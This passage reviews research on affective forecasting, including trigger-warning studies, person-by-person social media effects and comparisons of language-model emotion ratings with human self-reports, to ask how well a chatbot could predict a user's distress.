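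People may also predict their reactions better when the event is familiar. Anyone who uses social media has probably read many hostile comments about immigrants and knows roughly how such comments make them feel, but few people have heard a stranger use a racial slur and then had to decide whether to work with that person.

### Summaries and full texts

Forecasters in the playpen and disaster studies predicted their reactions to articles they had not read, so they may have misjudged the articles rather than their feelings. The four-sentence summaries gave the main facts of the baby's death, including where the playpen came from and how long the babysitter was away, but forecasters still had to imagine how the story was told in the full article. Gilbert and colleagues call this problem misconstrual, which means imagining an event that differs from the one that happens.

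Dorison, Minson and Rogers (2019), in *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts*, found that people who had voted for Hillary Clinton overestimated how bad they would feel while watching Donald Trump's inaugural address or reading statements by Trump's voters. Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake about speeches by the other party's senators. They overestimated because they expected to disagree with the other side more than they actually did. This error is partly about what the speech will contain. A language model that predicts the effect of its own finished draft already has the full text, so not knowing the content can't explain its errors.

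Better information doesn't always make forecasts more accurate, however. Kawakami and colleagues showed another group of forecasters a video of the scene, filmed from the volunteer's point of view. These forecasters heard exactly what was said and still expected to be more upset than the people in the room had been. Only 17% of them said they would choose the white actor as a partner, compared with 73% of the people who faced the choice.

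In *Psychological distance in hedonic prediction and consumption*, Ebert and Meyvis (2020) avoided the problem of summaries by giving everyone the full text. In their first study, 52 students read a sad story about a girl who dies of meningitis. Experiencers learned beforehand that the story was either real or fictional, then rated how sad, distressed and absorbed they had been, from 1 to 9. Forecasters read the story without this information, then predicted how they would have reacted if they had known from the start that it was real, or that it was fictional. A second study, with 249 students, used a story about a fatal fire in a student dormitory and varied how long ago the fire had happened. A third, with 241 students, repeated the first with some extra conditions.

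| Story and what readers knew | Predicted | Reported | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, real | 6.28 | 5.79 | +0.49 |
| Meningitis, fictional | 3.79 | 6.18 | −2.39 |
| Fire, recent | 6.23 | 5.48 | +0.75 |
| Fire, ten years ago | 5.60 | 5.80 | −0.20 |
| Meningitis, real (repeat) | 6.97 | 6.59 | +0.38 |
| Meningitis, fictional (repeat) | 4.30 | 6.10 | −1.80 |

People who had the full text overestimated their reactions to real and recent events by less than a point, but they greatly underestimated how much a fictional story would affect them. They expected that knowing the story was invented would weaken their reaction, but it had little effect. Ebert and Meyvis argue that readers become too absorbed in a story to keep in mind that it is fictional. Reminding readers of this just before they gave their ratings made little difference, and they still rated the fictional story at 5.88.

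Unlike most forecasters, these students had just felt their own reaction to the story and only had to adjust it for the label. That may explain why their forecasts for the real stories were so close. Their errors about fiction are more striking because they knew how the story had affected them and still adjusted too far. The studies used only two stories, and the score includes absorption, which isn't a form of distress. Even so, they show that people don't always overestimate how upsetting a text will be. A model that treated "this is only fiction" as a reason to expect little distress could make the same error.

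### Delays and harms that ratings miss

The timing of emotion ratings can matter as much as what forecasters have read. In the playpen experiment, readers first rated how well written the article was and how well it had held their attention, and only then rated their feelings. Forecasters predicted how they would feel if they read the article, but were not told about the two earlier questions. Readers' feelings may have subsided while they answered those questions, in which case part of the apparent forecasting error would come from the difference in timing.

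In the same paper, Ebert and Meyvis found that a short delay can change reactions. Students who had just won a small prize were equally happy whether they would receive it at once or in four weeks. But when they first spent two or three minutes on an unrelated task with visual patterns, those who had to wait were less happy than those who did not. Gilbert and colleagues recognised a related problem with their own experiments. Because they had measured feelings only once, they could not be sure that people who seemed to have recovered had ever felt bad.

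A low distress rating also doesn't show that a text was harmless. Kawakami's volunteers reported no extra distress after racist remarks, but if anything they chose the white actor more often than they did after silence. The person the remark was about could be worse off even though the bystanders felt fine. In Dardenne's experiment, a friendly speech impaired women's memory. Asking people only how upset they are could miss both effects.

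### What trigger warnings measure

Studies of trigger warnings can look like more evidence that people expect texts to be worse than they are. A trigger warning tells people that the material they are about to see may bring back painful memories or emotions. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined 12 studies, most of which randomly assigned people to receive a warning or not. Warnings increased people's negative feelings before they saw the material by 0.43 standard deviations (d = 0.43). They made almost no difference to feelings afterwards (d = 0.02). People's heart rates also changed in anticipation, according to the British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?*

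Neither number measures a forecasting error, because the meta-analysis compares people who saw a warning with people who did not, rather than each person's prediction with what they later felt. The 0.43 concerns anticipatory feelings, which people have now because of something they expect. A forecast is a belief about how they will feel later. Suppose a warning raises two readers' anxiety from 20 to 35 out of 100 while they wait, and the text then leaves both at 60. If one predicted 60 and the other predicted 90, the first forecast was correct and the second was 30 points too high, but the meta-analysis could not distinguish the two readers.

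The 0.02 has a similar limit. It means that warned and unwarned people felt about equally bad after the material, and both groups may have felt terrible. The two numbers measure the impact of the warning, which is also a text. On average, the warning made people feel worse for a short time and did not reduce their distress at the material that followed. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* points out that the evidence covers a narrow range of situations. Most studies lasted a single session and measured feelings immediately, so they reveal little about the effect of seeing warnings for months. Most samples included trauma survivors, so the results are at least relevant to the people for whom warnings are intended.

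In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 60% of the students surveyed agreed that a warning would make them feel more negative beforehand, which fits the average effect that Bridgland and colleagues found. But 48% thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, whereas the experiments found that warnings either had no effect on avoidance or, in some circumstances, increased interest. The students predicted only the direction of these effects and did not take part in the experiments, so their answers cannot show how accurately people forecast the amount of distress.

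## How reactions differ between readers, and how people judge them

A text can have no effect on average and still hurt some of its readers. Suppose that 1,000 people read an article. It makes no difference to 900 of them, 50 feel 20 points better on a scale from 0 to 100 than they would have felt without it, and 50 feel 20 points worse. The average effect is zero, but the article has harmed 5% of its readers. Researchers call this variation between people effect heterogeneity. A model that forecast the average reaction perfectly would predict no change for every reader, and it would be wrong by 20 points for 100 of them.

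### Why the same text affects people differently

Valkenburg and Peter (2013), in *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model*, sort the reasons people react differently to media into three kinds. Dispositional factors include personality, beliefs and current mood. Developmental factors are a person's mental, emotional and social maturity, which matters most in childhood and early adulthood. Social factors include family, friends, school and cultural norms.

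In the model, all of these factors affect both what people choose to read or watch and how strongly they react to it, so it is risky to generalise from people who chose a text to people who did not. For example, the rejected applicant asked the chatbot what she had done wrong. Applicants who take criticism badly may be less likely to ask. If so, the reactions of those who do ask would make the reply seem gentler than it would be for applicants in general.

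Valkenburg and Peter see strong evidence that people's dispositions affect their choices, but weaker evidence that dispositions affect their reactions. Some of the weaker evidence comes from films. Empathetic viewers react more emotionally to sad or frightening films, and young children get more agitated than older ones at frightening scenes, even unrealistic ones. Viewers also pick up each other's emotions, and parents can calm a child by explaining what is happening. People can dampen their own reactions by looking away or by thinking about the material differently. Because mood and company change from day to day, their model implies that the same person may react differently to similar texts on different days.

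The model is more useful for organising explanations than for making forecasts, because almost any difference between two readers fits under one of its three headings, and it doesn't predict how large the resulting difference in distress will be.

Depression may change people's reactions more than their choices. Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media*, followed 479 adolescents for 100 days. Those with depression posted as often and scrolled for as long as the others, but reported feeling twice as insecure. This does not show that social media affected them more, because they may also feel more insecure offline.

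### What one experiment can and cannot find

A single randomised experiment could not identify the 50 people harmed by the article in the example. Suppose researchers pick 500 of the 1,000 people at random to read it, and then ask everyone how distressed they are. A reader who reports 70 might have reported 50 without the article, or might have reported 70 anyway.

The article would make the readers' scores slightly more spread out. If distress scores without the article have a standard deviation of 20 and are unrelated to how people react to it, the standard deviation among readers would be about 21. Researchers would usually miss such a small difference in an experiment of this size. Even if they detected it, they would learn only that reactions vary, not whose were bad.

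They could also compare groups defined in advance. If most of the 50 had recently lost a job, the experiment might show that the article upsets recently unemployed readers on average, but not which of them it upsets.

Repeated measurement can help because it lets researchers compare people with themselves. Suppose each of the 1,000 people reads an article of the same kind on some evenings and nothing on others, and chance decides which. Suppose also that each person's distress varies from evening to evening, for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 15. With n evenings of each type, the standard error of one person's estimated effect is:

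SE = 15 × √(2/n)

With one evening of each type, the standard error is 21 points, which is larger than the effect. If the researchers flagged everyone who seemed more than 10 points worse off after reading, they would flag about 325 people, but the articles would harm only 34 of them. With 25 evenings of each type, the standard error falls to about 4 points. The same rule would then flag about 58 people, including nearly all of the 50 whom the articles harm.

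*Negative affect mediates the association between negative news exposure and eye-tracking measures* reports an experiment with the smaller design, in which 42 students watched 15 minutes of negative news on one visit and 15 minutes of control news on another, in random order. Negative feelings rose overall after the negative news, but one visit of each type is too few to tell which students the news upset.

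More visits would help only if people reacted similarly each time and one evening's article did not affect their mood the next evening. A person can read an article for the first time only once, so 25 visits would require 25 different articles, and the result would apply to a kind of text rather than to a particular one.

### Effects estimated person by person

In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) surveyed 63 adolescents aged 14 and 15 six times a day for a week. Each time, the adolescents reported how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour. On average, they felt neither better nor worse after passive use (looking at content without interacting with anyone). But according to the estimates for individuals, 46% felt better and 10% felt worse.

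*Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects* (Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers, 2024) describes a study in which 387 adolescents each answered up to 126 surveys over three weeks. The average effect of browsing on happiness was again zero. In the longest study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), 479 adolescents completed 44,211 daily diaries over 100 days. Each evening, participants reported how happy they had felt that day and how long they had spent on their three favourite platforms.

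| Study | Type of use | Worse | Little or no difference | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyens and colleagues | Any passive use in the past hour | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Valkenburg and colleagues | Browsing | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| van der Wal and colleagues | Total time that day | 64% | 24% | 11% |

Part of the gap between 10% and 64% probably comes from what the researchers measured. In the 100-day study, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative effects, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive effects or none. The adolescents in the first study mostly used WhatsApp and Instagram. The first two studies also used different cutoffs between a small effect and no effect. The 10% in the first study was only six people.

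None of these studies randomly assigned when adolescents went online. A lonely day could cause both a low mood and more scrolling, so a negative association doesn't prove that social media caused the harm.

The estimated effect of social media on an adolescent's happiness in one period is also a poor predictor of the effect in a later period. *Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024) followed 297 adolescents for two three-week periods, six months apart. Adolescents who were happier than others in the first period were usually happier in the second (r = .73), but the estimated effects of social media on their happiness correlated at only .11. Just 3% of the adolescents had a negative effect in both periods. The first COVID-19 lockdown fell between the two periods, and the researchers changed how they asked about social media use. Imprecise estimates also lower the correlation,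 so the real effects may be more stable than .11 suggests. Still, if reactions to text are similarly unstable, knowing how a user took criticism might not help a chatbot much in predicting how the same user would take it six months later.

### How much of the variation is real?

Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) object in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?* that estimates for individuals will always differ, partly because of measurement error and chance. They think an average effect of zero is more likely to reflect no effect plus random variation than harms and benefits that happen to cancel out.

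Noise alone can make a harmless text seem to have harmed some people. If a text affects nobody, but the estimate of its effect on each person has a standard error of 10 points, about 16% of people will still seem more than 10 points worse off.

The statistical reply is that researchers can estimate how much of the spread is noise and subtract it. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects:

variance of estimates = variance of true effects + variance of errors

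Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 12.5 points and a standard error of 10. The true effects then have a standard deviation of √(12.5² − 10²) = 7.5. A multilevel model, which analyses everyone's data together, makes this correction. It also moves each person's estimate towards the group average, with noisier estimates moving further. These adjusted estimates are better guesses about individuals, but they vary less than the true effects do across the population. The table shows what each set of numbers would imply if the average effect were zero and the effects followed a bell curve.

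| | Standard deviation | More than 10 points worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 12.5 | 21% |
| True effects | 7.5 | 9% |
| Adjusted estimates | 4.5 | 1% |

In this example, counting raw estimates therefore exaggerates the share of people harmed, while counting adjusted estimates understates it. Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025), in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, reanalysed data from Beyens and colleagues, who had counted adjusted estimates. The adjusted estimates had a standard deviation of 0.27 on the seven-point happiness scale, but the model's estimate for the true effects was 0.42. The reanalysis treated changes smaller than 0.14 points as negligible because people would hardly notice them. Using that threshold, it estimated that passive use goes with lower happiness for 23% of the population rather than 10%, with a plausible range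 from 8% to 39%.

Yet only one of the 63 adolescents had a clearly non-negligible effect, which was positive. For the other 62, there was not enough data to tell whether they felt better, worse or about the same. Researchers can therefore have evidence that a text or activity harms some people without being able to identify any of them.

Even the estimate for the population depends on assuming that effects follow a bell curve. In the 1,000-reader example they do not, because most readers are unaffected and a few react strongly. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would put about 21% of readers more than 5 points worse off, but the true figure is 5%.

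Valkenburg and colleagues reply to their critics that their later models separate real variation from noise and can test whether the effect on each person is statistically significant. Browsing social media had a negative effect on 20% of the 387 adolescents, but the effect was significantly negative for only 5% and significantly positive for 3%. They conclude that it may be safe to assume that social media harms 5% of young people, or nearly four million in the United States.

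This seems too confident. Even if browsing affected nobody, conventional tests would find a significant negative effect for about 2.5% of people and a significant positive effect for another 2.5%. False alarms are probably rarer in Valkenburg and colleagues' model because it adjusts the estimates, but the model will also miss some adolescents whom browsing does harm. The 5% is the share for whom the evidence was strong, and the share harmed could be higher or lower.

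Real differences between people can also be too small to matter. Using published results from Beyens and colleagues, Johannes and colleagues calculated that for 95% of adolescents, five extra minutes of passive use would be associated with a change in happiness between −0.41 and +0.53 points. Fewer than one adolescent in 10,000 would have a meaningful change if the threshold were a full point. That is a demanding threshold for five minutes of use, and a lower one would include far more adolescents.

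Johannes and colleagues recommend looking for characteristics that explain who reacts badly, which would also help a forecaster more than knowing what percentage of people do. Valkenburg and colleagues found that envy was one such characteristic. Browsing had a negative effect on 25% of the adolescents who felt envious while doing it, compared with 13% of the others. Knowing who felt envious would improve a forecast, but predicting that all the envious adolescents would feel worse would be wrong for 75% of them.

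### Physical reactions to news

People's bodies also react differently to the same news. For *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir tested people in 17 countries on six continents. The 1,156 volunteers watched seven BBC World News stories while finger sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, according to MinnPost's *Worldwide, humans are more responsive to negative news, study suggests* (2019).

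On average, skin conductance and heart rate variability were higher during negative stories than during positive ones. But the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* reports that the difference was not statistically significant in every country and varied greatly between individuals. People within the same country also differed considerably, so knowing where a reader lives would be of limited help in predicting their reaction.

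Some of this individual variation must be noise, because seven stories allow only a few comparisons per person. The sensors also couldn't distinguish viewers upset by a negative story from those who simply found it gripping.

### Forecasting someone else's feelings

People who predict how others will feel show the same impact bias as people who predict their own feelings. They make this mistake about both friends and strangers, even when they have other information.

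Empathic forecasts also correlate more closely with what the other person expects to feel than with what that person later feels. Suppose the rejected applicant and her friend had both predicted that her distress would be 80 after a rejection, and she then reported 50. The friend understood her fears, which might have helped in comforting her beforehand, but the friend's forecast was as wrong as her own. When a forecaster and the person concerned agree about how upsetting something will be, they may both be wrong.

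### When group labels make forecasts worse

Being told which group a person belongs to can make forecasts of that person's feelings less accurate. Tatiana Lau, Carey Morewedge and Mina Cikara found this in five experiments on politics and sport (*Overcorrection for Social-Categorization Information Moderates Impact Bias in Affective Forecasting*, 2016).

PsyPost's *Stereotypes skew our predictions of others’ pains and pleasures* (2016) describes an experiment with 859 people in the United States around the 2014 Senate elections. Some participants predicted how a "person", a "Democrat" or a "Republican" would feel the day after their party won or lost the majority. Others reported how they felt after the result. Forecasts for an unlabelled person were close to these reports. But forecasters overestimated how happy Republicans would be about winning and how sad Democrats would be about losing,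 whichever party they supported themselves.

The labels gave forecasters little useful information, because those who predicted the feelings of an unlabelled "person" also knew whether that person's party had won or lost. But the labels did add a stereotype of how Democrats or Republicans react. Students at the annual Harvard-Yale football game made a similar mistake. They overestimated how unhappy a "Yale" fan would be about losing, but were more accurate when the question did not name the fan's university.

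When forecasters had to answer quickly, their forecasts became less extreme for people labelled by group, but not for unlabelled people. Lau and colleagues conclude that people first imagine how anyone would react, then adjust too far for the group. Stereotypes explained this overadjustment better than memories of unusually extreme group members did.

The experiments show that people can exaggerate how much a group label matters, and a language model that adjusts its forecasts for labels could do the same. Some facts about a reader are still worth considering. A recent bereavement, for example, might well change how someone reacts to an article about death, and a forecaster who ignored it could make a large error.

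### The third-person effect

People also tend to expect media to affect others more than themselves, a tendency that communication researchers call the third-person effect. Much of the research is about whether messages such as propaganda and advertising change people's opinions or behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about distress.

If people in a group accurately predicted both their own reactions and everyone else's, the two sets of predictions would have the same average, because each person is one of the "others" to everyone else. Suppose the group's members expect an article to raise their own distress by 10 points on average, and everyone else's by 20. At least one of those averages must be wrong, but we can't tell which without measuring the actual reactions. If the article raises distress by 8 points on average, people were roughly right about themselves and overestimated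 its effect on others. If it raises distress by 19, they were roughly right about others and underestimated their own reactions.

A reader who expects others to react more strongly can still be correct. In the 1,000-reader example, each of the 900 unaffected readers would be right to think that the article affects some people more than it affects them, and would be wrong only if they thought it upset most people.

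Because of the third-person effect, raters may give different answers about the same text depending on whose feelings they predict. Someone who doubts that an insult would upset her may still expect it to upset an average reader. Buechel and Hahn asked their *EmoBank* raters about an average reader, and the raters might have given unpleasant sentences milder ratings if asked about their own feelings.

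## How well models match people's reports of emotion

Language models predict the average emotional reaction of a group fairly well, but are much worse at predicting what one person reports. Their scores depend on whose feelings the researchers asked about and who supplied the correct answers. A model that accurately predicts how viewers react to film clips may therefore not predict how a rejected applicant feels when reading a chatbot's reply.

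### Average ratings of words, images and videos

*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on words and images that large groups of people had already rated. In a typical prompt, the model had to rate the word "respectful" for happiness from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's ratings of words correlated with the average human ratings at .89 to .93 for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust, and at .90 for pleasantness. All five models did worst on arousal (how stirring rather than calming something is), with correlations from .59 to .81.

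Word lists are an easy test because they range from clearly pleasant to clearly horrible words, and very different items are easier to rank than similar ones. The human ratings are public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. A model can also rate "respectful" for happiness from the word's meaning, without predicting how anyone feels when reading it.

A master's thesis by Suominen (2026), *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, comes closer to forecasting feelings. It uses ratings from 519 people who watched short video clips and scored from 1 to 9 how strongly each clip made them feel a given emotion. The study covered 354 clips and 48 emotions and related qualities, with ten ratings for each combination. GPT-4.1 answered the same question ten times per clip, and Suominen averaged its answers. The model could not process video,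 so it received eight still frames from each clip and a transcript of any speech.

GPT-4.1's ratings correlated with the human averages at .71 for one set of video clips, most of which contained speech, and .77 for a set of silent clips. The human ratings of the videos were unpublished, so GPT-4.1 could not have memorised them. For 300 images that another group had rated years earlier, the correlation was .80. GPT-4.1 refused to rate four images, which showed subjects such as blood and surgical wounds, so the test left out some of the most upsetting material.

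GPT-4.1 usually rated the videos a little too low, by about 0.75 points for clips with speech and 0.38 for silent ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap was largest when people reported mild feelings, and Suominen suspects that the model missed cues such as music and tone of voice. For images, the model rated sadness 0.68 points too high, arousal 1.61 points too high, and pleasantness 1.34 points too low. The errors ran in opposite directions for videos and images, so no single correction would work for both.

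Newer models have not clearly done better. Suominen ran Grok 4.1 on the same material in January 2026 and found correlations of .65 and .68 for the videos and .80 for the images. Su and colleagues' study of literary excerpts found a correlation in the same range for the 2026 model GPT-5.6-sol, but it measured changes within an excerpt, so it isn't directly comparable.

### What averaging removes

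As in the 1,000-reader example, a model can predict an average exactly and still be wrong about many individuals.

Each rating can be split into a reaction that viewers share and a deviation that belongs to one viewer:

rating = shared reaction + personal deviation

If viewers' deviations from the shared reaction are unrelated to one another, averaging n ratings preserves the shared reaction and divides the variance of the deviations by n. Averaging ten viewers' ratings removes nine-tenths of that variance. Some of it is noise from careless or inconsistent answers, but the rest is real differences in how people react.

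Suominen's data show how much averaging hides. For the typical emotion in the clips with speech, the average ratings of two groups of five people correlated at .62. Write ρ for the correlation between two individual viewers. The correlation between the averages of two separate groups of n viewers is then:

rₙ = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of .62 between the average ratings of groups of five implies that ρ, the correlation between two individual viewers' ratings, is about .25. By the same reasoning, one viewer's ratings should correlate at .43 with the average of the other nine, which is what Suominen found. A perfect forecast of the shared reaction would correlate with one viewer's ratings at only √ρ, or about .50. The table applies this limit to GPT-4.1's result for the typical emotion.

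| Correlation | Clips with speech | Silent clips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and the average of ten viewers | .65 | .79 |
| GPT-4.1 and one viewer (estimated) | .37 | .55 |
| Perfect forecast of the shared reaction and one viewer (estimated) | .50 | .65 |

A model could beat the result in the last row only by giving different forecasts for different viewers, and it would need information about each viewer to do that.

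Suominen also reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with the human average better than single participants did for more than 90% of emotions, and about as well as groups of five. The comparison with groups slightly favors the model, because GPT-4.1 was compared with an average of ten people, while each group of five was compared with another group of five, whose average is noisier. By the formula above, GPT-4.1's ratings predicted the average about as well as the ratings of three or four people would. That would be useful to a researcher who needs average ratings for thousands of clips, but it doesn't help much with one applicant.

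Running a model many times doesn't reproduce how much people's ratings differ. Ogg and colleagues ran each model 20 times to imitate 20 participants, and each model's ratings of the same item varied less than people's did.

*Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's Gemini with people on how strongly 550 clips evoked each of 80 emotions. The people had rated their own feelings while watching. For each clip, Gemini's ratings across the 80 emotions correlated with the human ratings at .37 on average. The ratings of two groups of participants correlated at only .31, partly because each emotion had only about four raters.

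Gemini was better at recognising which clips belonged together, such as those that frighten people, than at matching individual clips. Recognising these groups would help a chatbot avoid a frightening reply to a worried user, but it would help less in choosing between two drafts that both list the weaknesses in a cover letter.

### What authors say about their own emotions

Other tests compare models' answers with reports from a text's writer rather than its readers. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 writers in the United States. The writers labeled each of their posts with the emotions they believed it expressed, chosen from a list of 27, or marked it as neutral. For each post, six other people then tried to identify the writer's choices, as did GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude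 3.5 Sonnet.

In the table, precision is the share of guessed emotions that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's emotions that the guesses included. F1 combines the two.

| Who guessed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five models | .38 | .50 | .40 |
| People of the author's age group, gender and race | .38 | .29 | .32 |
| People who differed on at least two of these | .36 | .24 | .28 |

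The models beat people because they detected more of the authors' emotions. When the models predicted an emotion, they were no more likely to be right than people who resembled the author. Agreement with the authors was still low to fair for both people and models, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0 to .45 depending on the emotion (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

People and models both did well when a post contained a word like "happy" or a phrase like "thank you". They did badly on posts such as one that simply introduced a pet dove, which its writer had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. They also struggled with Reddit comments, which they saw without the rest of the conversation, and with posts that sounded emotional but that their writers had labelled neutral. A chatbot may therefore do well with an applicant who writes "I'm gutted" and badly with one who just pastes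 in the rejection email.

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested models on emotions that people had disclosed without a researcher asking. They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts containing statements such as "I feel panicked", hid the emotion word, and asked 14 models to fill it in. The dataset, EXPRESS, includes 251 emotion words. GPT-4o gave the exact word 31% of the time, or 36% when it first saw four similar posts with the answers included.

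Exact matching is a harsh standard because it counts "angry" as wrong when the author's word was "furious". Shu and colleagues also checked whether the model's word and the author's word had the same links to eight basic emotions and to positive and negative sentiment. GPT-4o met this looser standard 39% of the time, or 44% when given examples. Giving it 1,000 more words of the post did not change its accuracy, and most of the models that the researchers asked to reason step by step did worse.

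RoBERTa, a far smaller 2019 model built to fill in missing words, restored the exact word 32% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o did when given no examples. This suggests the test partly measures knowledge of common phrasing.

Three emotion experts then judged 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the author disagreed, without knowing who had chosen each word. A majority preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89, so many of the model's errors were at least plausible. But the experts were judging which word fitted the post, and the author may have had reasons for choosing "panicked" that the post didn't mention. If a benchmark treated the experts' choices as correct, it would count many of GPT-4o's disagreements with the authors as successes.

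### Self-reports and outside annotators

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) reports the test most like a chatbot conversation. In it, 179 people discussed customer-service problems in writing with a supposed chatbot. Hidden staff wrote the replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. After their first conversation, participants labelled the emotions they had felt at each message. Three outside annotators labelled the same 838 messages.

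The annotators agreed fairly well with each other but poorly with the participants' self-reports. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was .61 among the annotators and .21 between the annotators and the self-reports. A model could therefore reproduce the annotators' labels perfectly and still predict poorly what the participants said they felt.

Annotators often missed fear, relief and admiration. In more than 70% of the cases where the participant or the annotators reported one of these emotions, only the participant did. For desire, only the annotators reported it in 91% of such cases. Labat and colleagues suggest that annotators relied on obvious wording, such as "want" for desire and "thank you" for gratitude. A worried but polite customer could easily have seemed only grateful.

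The participants were mostly students playing customers with invented problems, and they labelled their feelings from memory. Each message had only one self-report, so some of the disagreement may come from participants labelling inconsistently. People whose flights had really been cancelled might also show their feelings more clearly.

### Predicting a conversation partner's next emotion

A chatbot choosing between drafts has to predict the user's reaction before the user has written anything. Labat and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by giving GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, a customer's last message and the reply to it, then asking it to name the emotion in the customer's next message. It was right 21% of the time in English and 16% in Dutch, while smaller models trained on these conversations reached about 55%.

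The trained models' lead is less impressive than it looks. Annotators had labelled 49% of customer messages as neutral, so always answering "neutral" would probably come close to 55%. When rare emotions counted as much as common ones, the trained models had an F1 of .16 to .18 and GPT-5 nano had .13 to .15. The models were also scored against the annotators' labels, so the test doesn't show how well any of them predicted what customers would say they felt.

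Earlier researchers tried to predict reactions that people keep to themselves. In *Forecasting Implicit Emotions Elicited in Conversations* (2024), Koga, Kando and Miyao give the example of a man whose colleague wonders aloud whether they can finish a project in time. He feels apprehensive but answers that they will be fine. A system trained on his answer would wrongly learn that the remark made him optimistic.

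Koga and colleagues trained Llama 2 on dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, in which annotators had labelled the listener's emotion as positive, negative or neutral. The model's average F1 for positive and negative reactions was 28%, compared with 10% for random guessing. When the model was given only the latest remark, without the earlier conversation, its score fell to 12%.

In *Hi-EF*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a similar test from 3,069 sequences of four television clips. A system sees three clips and predicts the emotion one character will show in the fourth. Their best system, which combined images, sound and text, chose correctly among seven emotions 35% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 24% when each emotion counted equally, compared with 14% for guessing. They did not test a chat model. In the published version of the paper, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2026) argue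 that forecasting is more feasible when limited to two people influencing each other.

Television characters don't have feelings to report, so both of these tests measure whether a system can predict which emotions annotators will see in a scene. The table shows whose emotions each test is about and who supplied the correct answers.

| Test | Whose emotions | Who supplied the answers |
|---|---|---|
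| Ogg and colleagues | Readers of words, viewers of images | The readers and viewers, averaged |
| Suominen | Viewers of videos and images | The viewers, averaged |
| Asanuma and colleagues | Viewers of videos | The viewers, averaged |
| Li and colleagues | Authors of posts | The authors |
| Shu and colleagues | Authors of posts | The authors |
| Labat and colleagues, forecasting | Customers answering a reply | Outside annotators |
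| Koga and colleagues | Television characters listening to a remark | Outside annotators |
| Wang and colleagues | Television characters in conversation | Outside annotators |

None of these tests compares a prediction for a particular reader with that reader's own report. The two tests that used authors' own labels included only models released in 2024 or earlier, so current models might score higher.

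### Emotions that are too mild or too tidy

In EXPRESS, the best chat models used some words far too often, including "anxious", "frustrated", "overwhelmed" and "grateful", where people had written more varied words such as "restless", "panicked", "irritated" and "disheartened". The models also tended to weaken strong emotions, predicting "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified".

A model that mistakes terror for ordinary fear may be too blunt, so underestimating the strength of an emotion is worse than choosing the wrong synonym if the aim is to avoid upsetting someone. GPT-4.1's ratings for videos were also too low, whereas people forecasting emotions tend to make the opposite error, known as impact bias. But GPT-4.1's ratings of sadness and arousal for images were too high, so there isn't enough evidence to say that models generally underestimate emotion.

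Models also treat emotions as more distinct from one another, and each emotion as more uniform, than people do. *Too Categorical to be Human* compares 72 people in the United States with eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, both released in 2026. People and models read 270 everyday scenarios, each naming the emotion it was supposed to cause. They were asked to imagine being in the situation and rate it on 17 questions, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it required.

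The researchers then trained a simple classifier to guess the emotion from the ratings alone. Its F1 was .26 with people's ratings, but between .63 and .80 with the models' ratings. One person's guilt might involve a lot of effort and another's hardly any, whereas a model gave similar ratings to most scenarios about guilt. The newest models had the least variation within an emotion and the sharpest boundaries between emotions. Models also resembled each other more than different groups of people did. These differences remained when the researchers controlled for noise in people's ratings.

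When the prompt didn't name the emotion, the models inferred an emotion other than the intended one 47% of the time on average. Their ratings varied more than when the emotion was named, but still less than people's. The models also rated the same unpleasant scenarios as less aversive when prompted about somebody else in the situation than when prompted to imagine being in it. A model's forecast of distress might therefore depend on whether the prompt uses "you" or "the user".

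A model may correctly identify the applicant's disappointment but predict her reaction as if it were the usual kind. Two applicants could both accurately describe themselves as disappointed, though one blames herself and wants to know what to fix, while the other thinks the interviewers were unfair and would be infuriated by a list of her faults.

### Does it help to know who the person is?

Telling the models each author's age, gender and race made little difference in Li and colleagues' tests. The improvement in F1 was statistically significant (p = .0095), but the median stayed at .40. Human annotators who shared these traits with the author did better than those who did not, but only by .04 in F1.

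*Too Categorical to be Human* reports even less benefit from assigning a nationality. Telling a model to answer as a person from a particular country left its emotions just as uniform and sharply separated. Telling it to answer as someone with a particular personality, such as a very neurotic person, produced more variety, but the personalities that added the most variety also moved the ratings further from those of the human participants.

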